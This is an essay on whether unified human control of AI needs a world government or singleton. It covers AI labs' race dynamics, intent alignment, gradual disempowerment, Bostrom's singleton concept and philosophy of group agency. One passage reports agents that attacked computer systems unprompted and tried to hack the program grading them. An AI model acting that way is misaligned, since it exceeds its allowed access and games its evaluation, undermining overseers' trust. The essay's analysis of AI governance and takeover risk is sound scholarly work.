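# Whether unified human control of AI requires a world government or singleton

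## The question and the argument behind it

Unified human control of AI means that humans can settle on one course for it and make that course hold worldwide. Researchers in AI governance and political philosophy disagree about whether this requires a single global authority. The authority might be a world government, a public institution with the power to make and enforce laws for all states. It might also be some other kind of singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Either way, the people running it would hold more power than anyone has held before, which raises the question of whether AI would be under humanity's control or only theirs.

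The question arises even if every AI system obeys its user. Suppose one company tells its system to help build a stronger successor as quickly as possible. A rival company gives the same order because it expects to lose customers and investors if it falls behind. Two hostile governments do the same, each afraid of what the other's army will have in five years. All four would prefer that everyone slow down. Each could switch off its own systems, but none can make the others do so, and the race continues.

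Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would most like to race while its rival slows down. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down alone. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get their third choice when they could have had their second. Making AI more obedient would not change this ranking. A company that fears catastrophe more than it wants the lead may rank a joint slowdown highest, but it still has no reason to slow down first unless it trusts its rival to follow.

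### The race in late 2026

The race described here is close to the facts, though the obedient machines are imaginary. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace everyone at once. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Both are about as well placed as anyone to slow down a single company, but they asked for an international effort, which no single company can supply.

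In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The rivals still had to find a way to carry it out. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin described a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, identified competition from abroad and pushback from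 President Trump as further obstacles.

Talking about a joint slowdown carried a legal risk. Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support. By 21 September, an antitrust lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to Scripps News's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

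Another question was who should control a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the industry policing itself and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race it proposed to slow. The objection holds even if the proposal is sincere, because competitors have reason to distrust a rule that one of them writes for the rest, and the public did not choose who writes it.

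Some restraint has begun anyway. By November, Anthropic was working with outside evaluators who had access much like an employee's, and Amodei was proposing legislation with speed limits on self-improving AI (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei also called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. So a leading company will limit itself in some ways, but it cites what others would do as a reason for not going further.

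### What intent alignment leaves open

Researchers call the good behaviour of the machines in the imaginary case intent alignment. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gave the standard definition, that an AI is aligned with an operator H when it is trying to do what H wants it to do. The definition concerns only motives, so an assistant that buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H would rather have oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. Christiano also separated getting an AI to try to do the right thing from figuring out which thing is right, and included only the first in the definition.

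This definition describes a relation between an AI and one operator. A world with a billion users has a billion such relations, and all of them can hold while the users work against each other. Discussions of alignment often overlook this. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano first described an intent-aligned system as one that tries to do what "you" want, then as one that tries to do what "we" want, and described the typical failure as an AI at cross purposes with "humanity". The three words are interchangeable for one person with one machine, but not for rival companies.

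Official statements also leave open which humans AI should answer to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes misalignment as a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". A developer and a community can want opposite things, in which case no system can be aligned with both. Xi Jinping did not specify which humans he meant when he told Trump in November that AI should always remain under human control, in remarks reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

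Intent alignment is an assumption here, and present systems do not meet it. The other main reason for alarm in Amodei's September essay was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The assumption is still useful because it isolates the problems that disobedient machines do not cause and that making each machine more obedient would not solve.

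Aligning each AI system individually still seems to leave many problems. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system can match its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics, because other systems respond to what it does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites some experimental support from studies of groups of AI agents. One of these studies included models trained to follow the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and another gave the agents a shared cooperative objective. Neither the training nor the shared objective reliably produced good behaviour in the group. However, the studies define alignment in different ways, and none established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they are not a clean test.

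The best-known account of where this could lead is the gradual disempowerment thesis. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, without any revolt. In their account, these systems serve people partly because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because the systems need people in order to function. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whatever its leaders feel about them. That reason weakens once AI can do the work and the thinking. Votes and purchases also have less influence, since people have less to withhold. Kulveit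 and colleagues argue that the loss could become permanent, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

The thesis is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose ground. If the disruption also slowed AI progress, the process might stall. Other critics think loyal AI would be enough: if everyone kept control of their own property and had an aligned AI to represent them, these representatives could recognize the danger and negotiate a way to avoid it. Defenders of the thesis reply that loyal representatives may still fail at collective action problems, where each party's interests conflict with the joint solution. The two sides disagree about whether such problems get easier to solve as everyone involved gets smarter, which nobody has yet shown.

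In both the race and the slow loss of influence, people would choose a different course if they could choose together, but they have no way to make a joint choice that lasts. Unified human control would give them one. It requires both a joint decision and the means to ensure that it is followed. A unanimous resolution that three laboratories ignore would not amount to unified control, and neither would one laboratory being strong enough to impose its will on everyone else.

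### The four premises

The worry about a global authority can now be set out as an argument.

1. Humans control AI collectively only if humanity can decide and act as one agent.
2. A large, divided group is coherent only if it has a central procedure.
3. A procedure that binds everyone on AI must be a world government or other singleton.
4. Such a structure concentrates power so far that control belongs to those who run it and not to humanity.

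The conclusion is that collective control of AI is either incoherent or concentrated, because humanity has no consistent course to impose without a central procedure, and such a procedure lets a few people impose their own.

Suppose that humanity as a body controls AI. It can then decide and act as one agent (premise 1). An agent needs coherence, meaning that its decisions do not contradict one another, at one time or over time, and humanity can get coherence only from a central procedure (premise 2). That procedure must bind everyone, because a decision that some builders of AI can ignore does not hold worldwide, so it is a singleton (premise 3). Control then belongs to the people who run the singleton (premise 4), which contradicts the supposition that humanity as a body has it. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the idea of collective control has to reject at least one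 premise.

Each premise has some support. Premise 1 is appealing because nobody controls the overall direction of the race, even though every machine has somebody in charge of it. Premise 2 starts from how divided people are. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity lacks any "coherent, self-consistent objective function", that is, any single consistent ranking of outcomes that a machine or a government could pursue on its behalf. The paper argues that even nuclear deterrence has prevented catastrophe without any shared aim, and lasts only because each side expects immediate punishment for breaking with it. Critics of the argument can use the same example, because deterrence has so far worked without a central authority.

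The argument also depends heavily on what "central procedure" means in premise 2. If an agreed voting rule counts as one, premise 2 is easy to accept, but it is much less obvious that the procedure must be a singleton. If only a standing authority with the power to make final decisions counts, premise 3 is easier to accept and premise 2 is harder.

The case for premise 3 depends on the possibility of a holdout, an actor who can build dangerous AI and stays outside an agreement or breaks it. If one holdout can undo everyone else's restraint, the procedure must be able to stop any actor anywhere, and a body with that ability looks supreme whatever it is called.

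*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives a direct argument for premise 4. An AI powerful enough to dominate humanity, and fully aligned with a few people, would let those people take control of everyone else however they preferred. Better alignment would make their power more secure. This is a strong reason to fear a small group with sole command of such a system, but a weaker reason to fear an authority that answers to courts, voters or rival branches, because the argument assumes that the people in command can do as they like.

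Having power over people does not necessarily disempower them. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. Premise 4 therefore needs the further claim that a global authority over AI could not stay legitimate, or not for long.

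People who think humans need only keep AI within limits, with no single human will behind those limits, reject premise 1. Advocates of polycentric governance, in which many independent, overlapping decision-making centres take account of one another under shared rules, reject premise 2. Some people who put their hopes in agreements and mutual restraint reject premise 3. Among them, Lifland (2026) argues for a negotiated international slowdown in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Irving (2026) defends a pause that one laboratory starts alone and ends if the others do not follow in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. Constitutionalists reject premise 4, arguing that a global authority could divide its powers so that no part of it rules alone. One can also accept all four premises and still prefer a concentrated authority to an unchecked race, since the argument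 does not establish which is worse.

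## What a singleton is, and how it differs from a world government

According to premise 3, a procedure that binds everyone on AI must be a singleton. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as a singleton. Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a singleton has one agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

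A world government is a more specific idea than a singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes a "global leviathan" with supreme legislative, executive, adjudicative and enforcement powers, which is the version that liberal theorists mostly reject. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires only certain abilities, so very different kinds of entities could meet it.

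A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. So could a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, he would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as an agency in a broad sense.

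A moral code could also become a singleton. Suppose its followers must treat each other better than they treat outsiders. While there are few followers, outsiders lose little by not joining. Once there are many, and they can recognize each other, outsiders miss out on their help and so have a selfish reason to join, and eventually everyone does. If the code also prescribes enough to coordinate world society towards certain goals, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, even though nobody is in charge.

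Because of this range of cases, Bostrom calls the concept much broader and more abstract than that of a world government, which he describes as one type of singleton among many. But a world government might not be a singleton. Bostrom points out that a government of the whole Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach. A weak one would not count either, since a government whose provinces ignored it could hardly prevent threats to its supremacy. One old objection to world government, which the encyclopedia traces to Kant, is that the laws of so remote an authority would be ineffective.

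People often treat a singleton and a world government as the same thing. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of global rule, uses the word to mean a single world government. But an argument against one may not apply to the other. Many liberal theorists think that preventing war or environmental catastrophe does not require a world government. They could be right even if preventing these disasters requires some other kind of singleton, such as a permanent alliance of great powers.

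Bostrom also says that a singleton need not be monolithic. The definition concerns only the highest level of decision-making, so there could be an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals below it, as there are in a liberal democracy. The inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would be rigid, unimaginative or prone to micromanagement just because large human bureaucracies often are. However, a singleton that allowed this variety could still have a great deal of power over its inhabitants, just as a liberal state lets its citizens choose their jobs and religions but can still tax and imprison them.

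### Four dimensions

Bostrom's definition combines several features that can vary independently: how many top-level decision-makers there are, what range of matters they control, how well they enforce their decisions, and how long they keep their position.

A singleton can have several members, which makes it hard to count the deciders. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), for example, includes "a stable alliance of leading powers" among the possible singletons. A good test of whether an alliance is one decider is whether its members have bound themselves so tightly that none can leave or act alone when they disagree. Bostrom imagines future agents binding themselves permanently by scanning each other's minds and controlling their own motivations, which present governments cannot do.

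Scope is the range of matters the agency controls. Bostrom seems to have wide control in mind, since taxation and territory are central to what states do. Enforcement is the agency's ability to get its way when others resist, especially the strongest actors. An agency does not have effective control of the world if the two biggest armies disobey it, even if everyone else obeys.

The definition is least clear about whether a singleton is permanent. Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", which suggests that it might also fall. But an agency that can prevent any threat to itself should not fall unless it chooses to or makes a mistake. The most natural way to reconcile the two is that a singleton can defeat every challenger it now faces but may lose that ability as technology changes.

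### Hard cases

The United Nations Security Council is the closest existing body to a global authority over war and peace. Its decisions can bind every UN member, and it can impose sanctions and authorize the use of force. It is not a singleton, because any of its five permanent members can veto its substantive decisions, so it cannot coerce the states most able to defy it or anyone they choose to protect. Abolishing the veto would not make it a singleton, because the council has no army and would still have to rely on troops from the states it was trying to overrule.

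A worldwide treaty that controls only AI chips is a closer case. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence. The draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. For post-training, which is further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10<sup>23</sup>. The treaty would cover groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a threshold meant to exclude most household and personal use. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policies and approve inspections by unanimous consent.

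This would not be a singleton either. It has two top-level deciders, and the council cannot act when they disagree. Its scope is also narrow, since it controls large-scale computing and leaves taxes, borders and most of the law to states. But if it worked, it would hold the whole world to one course on AI, so it could make premise 3 false. The full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warns that advances in AI would make it less effective. If dangerous systems came to need far fewer chips, governments would have to let the treaty fail or extend it to smaller computers and perhaps to research. Extending it would make it more like a singleton.

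Suppose next that one state could defeat all its rivals but has left them alone. Bostrom defines a singleton by its abilities, and this state arguably can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could create a singleton, but it is not one while its rivals tax their own people, run their own armies and develop their own weapons, because they remain independent deciders at the highest level. Its ability to defeat them may also be less useful than it looks. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* points out that a nation state will rarely risk losing all its territory for the chance of a tenth more. A state that could win only through a ruinous war does not control its rivals in any ordinary sense. But if its rivals knew they would lose and therefore obeyed its every order, the state would be a singleton without having fought anyone.

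The seven-day week is a widely kept norm that nobody enforces. Revolutionary France introduced a ten-day week in 1793 and the Soviet Union tried weeks of five and six days from 1929, but both went back to seven without a global authority making them. The week is not a singleton, because it has no top-level decision-maker and can settle only which day it is. Bostrom's moral code differs in that its followers give outsiders a reason to join by treating them worse than fellow followers, and it directs society towards goals. A norm against building dangerous AI would need at least a similar penalty for outsiders, since a laboratory might gain a great deal by breaking it, whereas nobody gains much from a private calendar.

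### How the definition changes the argument

Bostrom writes that all possible singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. But something can solve one of these problems without being a singleton, as the seven-day week does.

Some uses of the word "singleton" come close to the converse. The entry on singletons at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". If that is enough, premise 1 implies a singleton without premises 2 and 3, since it requires humanity to decide and act as one agent.

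On an even broader reading, a singleton is any arrangement that solves a global coordination problem. Premise 3 is then true by definition, because a procedure that binds everyone on AI has solved one. But it is no longer alarming, because premise 4, that such a structure concentrates power, is false on this reading. Premise 4 would have to hold for every such arrangement, including convergence on shared values, where there may be no small group with power over the rest.

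On a narrow reading, a singleton has one top-level decision-maker that controls the major features of world affairs and can defeat any challenger. Premise 4 is much more plausible when applied to such a body. But premise 3 becomes a substantive claim about politics and technology, that nothing less than such a body could bind everyone on AI. A chip treaty that two governments kept for fifty years would be evidence against premise 3.

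The argument works only if "singleton" means the same thing in both premises. If someone accepts premise 3 because any successful coordination counts as a singleton, but accepts premise 4 while picturing a world dictatorship, the argument gives them no reason to believe its conclusion. Bostrom's examples make this mistake easy. One of them is a moral code, but it is hard to see how a moral code could control taxation and allocate territory, as his definition seems to require, unless its followers had institutions to do so. The narrow reading fits the two powers better, and it is the reading that makes the argument a serious challenge.

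### The treaty-limited singleton

A singleton in the narrow sense might still do very little. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton* similarly allows for diverse forms of organization inside a singleton, so long as they stay within strict limits. A treaty-limited singleton is one that enforces only certain agreed rules. It might stop anyone from building AI above a certain capability but leave schools, taxes, borders and other technologies to existing governments.

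A treaty-limited singleton differs from the chip treaty's council in that it could take over the schools but chooses not to. The council lacks that power, because its two members would have to agree and the states that obey it on chips could refuse to obey it on anything else.

An agency with limited powers would be attractive because it could protect people from an AI race without running their lives, but its limits would be hard to maintain. If outsiders could force the agency back within them, it would not be supreme and therefore not a singleton in the narrow sense. Otherwise, the limits would depend on something inside the agency, such as the character of its rulers, the design of the machine, or courts and elections that the rulers could not override. A promise from a small group that nobody can remove is much weaker protection than a working constitution. Even if the group kept its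 promise forever, power would still be concentrated, because a few people could decide for everyone.

The list of tasks might also grow. In Bostrom's account, the permanent alliance stays stable only if it has no outside rivals and regulates its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise. This might involve special taxes and a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds of agents. An agency set up only to enforce an AI treaty would have similar reasons to look beyond AI, because it would need money and would have to watch for coups and for new weapons that could destroy its inspectors. How far its tasks expanded would depend on how many things could bring it down. It could stay small if only a few large chip factories mattered, but it would have to watch nearly everyone if anyone with a laptop could build a rival to it.

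### The singleton hypothesis

According to this hypothesis, intelligent life that began on Earth will eventually come under some kind of singleton. Bostrom considers the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. It is a prediction, not a recommendation, since he thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

Bostrom argues partly from history. People have organized into increasingly large units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now multinational organizations and regional alliances. Extending the trend leads to a single unit. Technology might reinforce the trend, since better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI would make it easier to hold a large unit together. Bostrom acknowledges that cryptography could make strong central control harder. He also expects that an agency with a decisive lead in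 AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up.

People might also come to want a singleton if they thought nothing else could solve problems such as arms races. A catastrophe could speed this up. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

The possibility that a singleton would be perpetually stable also supports the hypothesis, though Bostrom does not make this argument explicitly. If singletons can form but never fall, even a small chance of forming one adds up. With a 1% chance each century, the probability that one has formed after *n* centuries is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 63% after 10,000 years and 95% after 30,000. This assumes the chance stays constant. If it started at 1% and halved every century, the total would never exceed 2%. Space settlement might reduce the chance in this way, because distant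 colonies would be hard for any one agency to rule. The hypothesis also does not say when a singleton will form. One that formed in 10,000 years would not help people trying to control AI now, so the hypothesis could be true even if premise 3 were false.

The historical trend is weaker evidence than it first appears. Bostrom begins *The Future of Human Evolution* by warning that past progress may have been partly luck and need not continue, and he later makes his extrapolation to a singleton conditional on the trend continuing. Recent events give some reason to doubt that it will. The economist Danny Quah argues that all the advanced economies are retreating from providing global public goods, and that an emerging "hyper-multipolarity" undermines the idea that one or a handful of nations matter more than all the others. Bostrom would presumably reply that a few decades of international politics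 are little guide to the long run, and he does caution against judging the hypothesis by passing trends.

A deeper problem is that the trend combines the number of people who cooperate, which has grown, with the size of the largest political units, which has not grown steadily. The British Empire once covered about a quarter of the world's land, more than any state does today, and the United Nations has gone from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up. Almost every state now belongs to the UN, but as an independent state. If cooperation keeps growing this way, the world would have a great many treaties, but that would be a singleton only on the broad reading.

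Another objection comes from *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a proposal for AI alignment, which argues that virtually every system with rigid top-down control creates pressure to challenge or redistribute that control, and that nature tends toward decentralized networks even inside individual organisms. The first point is a serious problem for a rigid singleton, although a future singleton might have surveillance that past empires lacked. The second is less damaging, because an animal with a decentralized nervous system still moves as one animal, which is roughly what Bostrom means when he says that a singleton need not be monolithic.

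The most literal objection, made in Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), is that some threats would destroy every possible agency whatever it did. The heat death of the universe would end all information processing. The decay of a false vacuum, in which space collapses into a lower-energy state, could spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If even one such threat exists, no agency has the first of Bostrom's two powers, the power to prevent any threat, so there can be no singletons.

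The objection works against the exact wording, but it fails if the definition is changed slightly to require only that a singleton be able to prevent threats from other agents. By the blog's definition, no agent can bring about a universal inevitable threat, so a singleton would not have to be able to prevent one. The standard would still be very high. A government could put down every rebellion for two hundred years and then lose to a weapon nobody had foreseen. Until then, nobody could have known whether it was a singleton or only a very successful state.

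## Whether humanity must be an agent to control AI

The argument for a singleton depends on its first premise, that humans control AI collectively only if humanity can decide and act as one agent. If people can settle on a course for AI and keep to it without forming a single agent, then it doesn't matter what central procedure such an agent would need.

### What makes a group an agent

The best-known account of group agency is in *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes their view that an agent has representations of the world (such as beliefs), motivations (such as desires), and the capacity to process both and act on them.

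A robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table is a simple example of an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, contrasts it with a sunflower, which reliably turns towards the sun but copes with almost no variation in its circumstances. The robot has to register each object's position and size and adjust its movements to suit. Agency requires this flexibility as well as a goal.

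Agency also requires consistency. An agent's judgments should fit the facts and each other, and its actions should fit its judgments. A robot that registered the same bottle as both upright and fallen would have a reason to lift it and a reason to leave it alone. An agent can still make occasional mistakes, such as misjudging a bottle in bad light. Consistency is harder for groups than for robots, partly because majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent.

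A company can meet these conditions. It has procedures for working out how much money it has, what to aim for and who should act, and these procedures stay in place when the staff change. Pettit contrasts this with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and act together, but they have no procedure for making other plans, so nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff.

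Humanity is far from being an agent, since it has no single plan. Suppose a laboratory announced tomorrow that its new system could design its own successors without help. An expert could guess what the American and Chinese governments would do, but eight billion people are not organized in any way that determines what humanity would do. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, denies that humanity is a group agent and says the same of mobs and supermarket queues, because they have no formal way of making decisions.

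A group can meet the conditions for agency even if its members are unwilling. Pettit requires only that members knowingly go along with their parts, which they might do to avoid starvation. Humanity could therefore become a single agent while most people hated the arrangement. A world dictatorship with a competent bureaucracy might meet every condition, so making humanity an agent would not by itself give people a share in controlling AI.

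### Duties without an agent

Philosophers have mostly discussed humanity's agency in connection with poverty and climate change. They ask whether humanity as a whole can have a duty to act, given the common view that only agents can have duties. Their answers matter for AI because they depend on what people can do together without being organized.

Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, argues that a duty can fall on everyone even though everyone together is not an agent. Someone must be able to respond to the duty, but the individual members can fill that role. Wringe's example is Germany in 1945. The German people arguably had a duty to bring Nazi leaders to justice under the law, but no German state existed to do it, and no individual could hold a trial alone. Individuals could, however, help organize a state with a just legal system. Similarly, if humanity ought to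 prevent dangerous AI, each person might have a duty to help build institutions that could prevent it.

Schwenkenbecher replies that Wringe conflates a duty to solve the problem with a duty to help. People can have duties only about what they do themselves, not about what someone else does. This is clearer once the institution exists, because its founders no longer decide what it does. It may come to have aims that few of them share, so they cannot have had a duty to guarantee that it would act well. The founders of a global authority over AI would probably lose control of it in the same way.

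Schwenkenbecher allows that people can hold a duty jointly if they are able to act jointly, which requires a shared goal and a belief that the others will contribute. Five passers-by at a car crash can act jointly, and so can five million people who cut their energy use as members of a campaign. If those five million each cut their use unaware of the others, their savings add up, but they are not acting jointly. Schwenkenbecher thinks humanity as a whole cannot act jointly because all humans are not in a position to form a common goal and contribute to it. Schwenkenbecher presents this as an empirical claim, so it could change, and accepts that smaller groups may have duties to tackle global problems.

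This objection is weaker for AI than for climate change. Nearly everyone burns fuel, but only a few organizations can train the most capable AI systems, and their leaders know each other. These organizations could plausibly act jointly, as the four biggest laboratories began to do when they endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. But most of humanity would have no part in that joint action.

Even a few organizations can fail to coordinate if each waits for the others. Suppose Anthropic promises to slow down if OpenAI does, and OpenAI promises to slow down if Anthropic does. Both can keep their promises while racing. Schwenkenbecher borrows a solution from the philosopher Robert Goodin, in which each party adds a second promise: "I will, provided that you would if I did." OpenAI's first promise makes that condition true for Anthropic, so Anthropic has to slow down, and the same reasoning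 applies to OpenAI. This requires no authority above the two companies, but they have to believe each other. On Schwenkenbecher's account, a party's duty to contribute lapses once it has good reason to think that the others will not.

In a later paper, *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe defends the idea that people can do things together without forming an agent. In one example, a boat is sinking near land, and the crew could bring it in if they had to carry only the passengers who cannot swim. The swimmers have no time to set up a decision procedure, but each can see that they should jump out. If they stay aboard and the others drown, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that they were not an agent and so could not have saved anyone.

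Like the swimmers, each laboratory can see what its part would be, and none can solve the problem alone. But a laboratory that stops may give a rival the lead, whereas a swimmer who jumps gives no advantage to those who stay aboard. The boat example shows that a group can have a capacity without being an agent, but not that the group will use it when its members would lose something by doing so.

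Wringe also rejects the philosopher Felix Pinkert's stricter account of joint ability, on which people can do something together only if there is one obvious way to do it and each believes that her part is needed. If a lack of such beliefs excused people, anyone could reduce a group's duties by spreading pessimism. For example, a company could release the public from any duty to stop AI by persuading people that nobody can stop it, which seems wrong.

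### Ability without control

Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, accepts that humanity has abilities but denies that it has obligations. On Collins's definition, a group that is not an agent can produce an outcome if each member can behave in a way that forms part of a pattern across the group, and the pattern would robustly secure the outcome. Success by luck is not robust, so fifty random philosophers lack the ability to all hit the bull's-eye tonight, even if by some fluke they do.

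Humanity has some odd abilities on this definition. It can make the Earth uninhabitable, and it can ensure that everyone able to touch their nose does so at four o'clock next Tuesday. The second sounds absurd only because people have no reason to do it. Collins points out that they would have one if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. Humanity can also restrain AI in this sense, because everyone able to build a dangerous system is also able not to, and no such system would exist if they all refrained. People who say that humanity cannot stop AI may be describing a lack of will.

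Obligations are different, according to Collins, because only something that can make decisions can have them. Even if every human decided to halt climate change, they would be making billions of decisions, each controlled by one person. A majority could decide for the group only if the group had a rule giving majorities that power, and a group with such a rule is already committed to the kind of unity that makes it an agent. Two companies that exchanged Goodin's reciprocal promises would slow down because of what both had said, but on Collins's view each would still have made its own decision.

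If Collins is right, humanity might be able to restrain AI while nobody is answerable for whether it does. Individuals would still have duties arising from the problem. A chief executive could be responsible for a training run and a diplomat for a failed negotiation, but the race could continue even if each did everything required of them. Collins leaves open whether humanity could be to blame afterwards. Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, thinks that a kind of collective regret can be appropriate in such cases, provided that people could have formed an agent able to prevent the harm. Wringe takes this as evidence that the group did have an obligation.

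Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, argues that Collins is too quick to attribute even abilities to unorganized groups, because an ability is a power that its owner can choose to use, and an unorganized group cannot choose. Albertzart imagines a large crowd of hopeless darts players. If each throw has a 1% chance of hitting the bull's-eye, the chance of at least one hit in 500 throws is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. The crowd is very reliable, but it seems wrong to credit the players with a joint ability when the result comes from sheer numbers. Albertzart would say that the crowd has only a potential to hit the bull's-eye, and that people have a joint ability only when they act jointly.

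Control is closer to what Albertzart describes, though how philosophers use the word "ability" may not matter much. Humanity is warming the planet through billions of ordinary actions, but few people would call this controlling the climate. Similarly, if AI progress stopped because investors lost their money and chips became too expensive, human behaviour would have restrained AI, but humans would not have controlled it. Unified human control requires people to settle on a course, which Collins's kind of ability does not include.

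### Agency on a single issue

It might still be helpful to imagine humanity as an agent. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, Toby Ord asks what humanity would do if it were a coherent and sufficiently wise agent. Ord acknowledges that humanity is not really like this, and the approach hides how hard it is for individuals to get others to cooperate. But it draws attention to questions that no government has to answer, such as how much risk the species should accept before it has secured its survival.

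The exercise can help people work out what to aim for, but it does not provide anyone to carry out the plan. It can also mislead people about who has decided. If a few researchers conclude, even after careful work, that humanity would choose to pause AI for twenty years, that is still the researchers' conclusion and not humanity's.

Real agency might be easier to achieve on one issue than on everything. *Can There Be a Global Demos?* (2010), by Christian List and Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, allows that a collection of people might be able to act as a group agent on some issues but not others. Small groups are often like this. A divorced couple, for example, may make consistent decisions together about their children but be unable to do so about money.

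This makes premise 1 less demanding, because humanity could control AI without holding consistent views on religion, trade and fishing rights. To be an agent with respect to AI, it would only need to make consistent decisions about AI, for example by not licensing a system in March and banning the chips it runs on in April. But AI is hard to separate from other issues. Governments want it for their armies and economies, so a decision about training runs is partly a decision about defence and growth, on which they are much less likely to act as one.

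### How the world got rid of smallpox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a global eradication campaign to the World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote. The assembly agreed the next year, but the campaign had little money and made slow progress. In 1966 the assembly approved, by two votes, a budget for a more intensive effort.

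At the time there were perhaps 10 to 15 million smallpox cases a year. The WHO could not order any government to take part. It set standards for vaccine, sent advisers and collected reports, while national health services did most of the work. At the height of the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated huge amounts of vaccine and the United States supported the campaign in West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

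The historian Paul Greenough has documented intimidation and forced vaccination in the campaign's last years in South Asia. But the coercion was local, and no world state backed it.

Humans produced the end of smallpox, chose it, and could have changed their minds along the way. Humans also produced the extinction of the dodo, through hunting and the animals they brought to Mauritius, but nobody chose it. Producing an outcome does not require an agent beyond the people whose combined actions cause it, so premise 1 would be false if it were only about producing restraint in AI.

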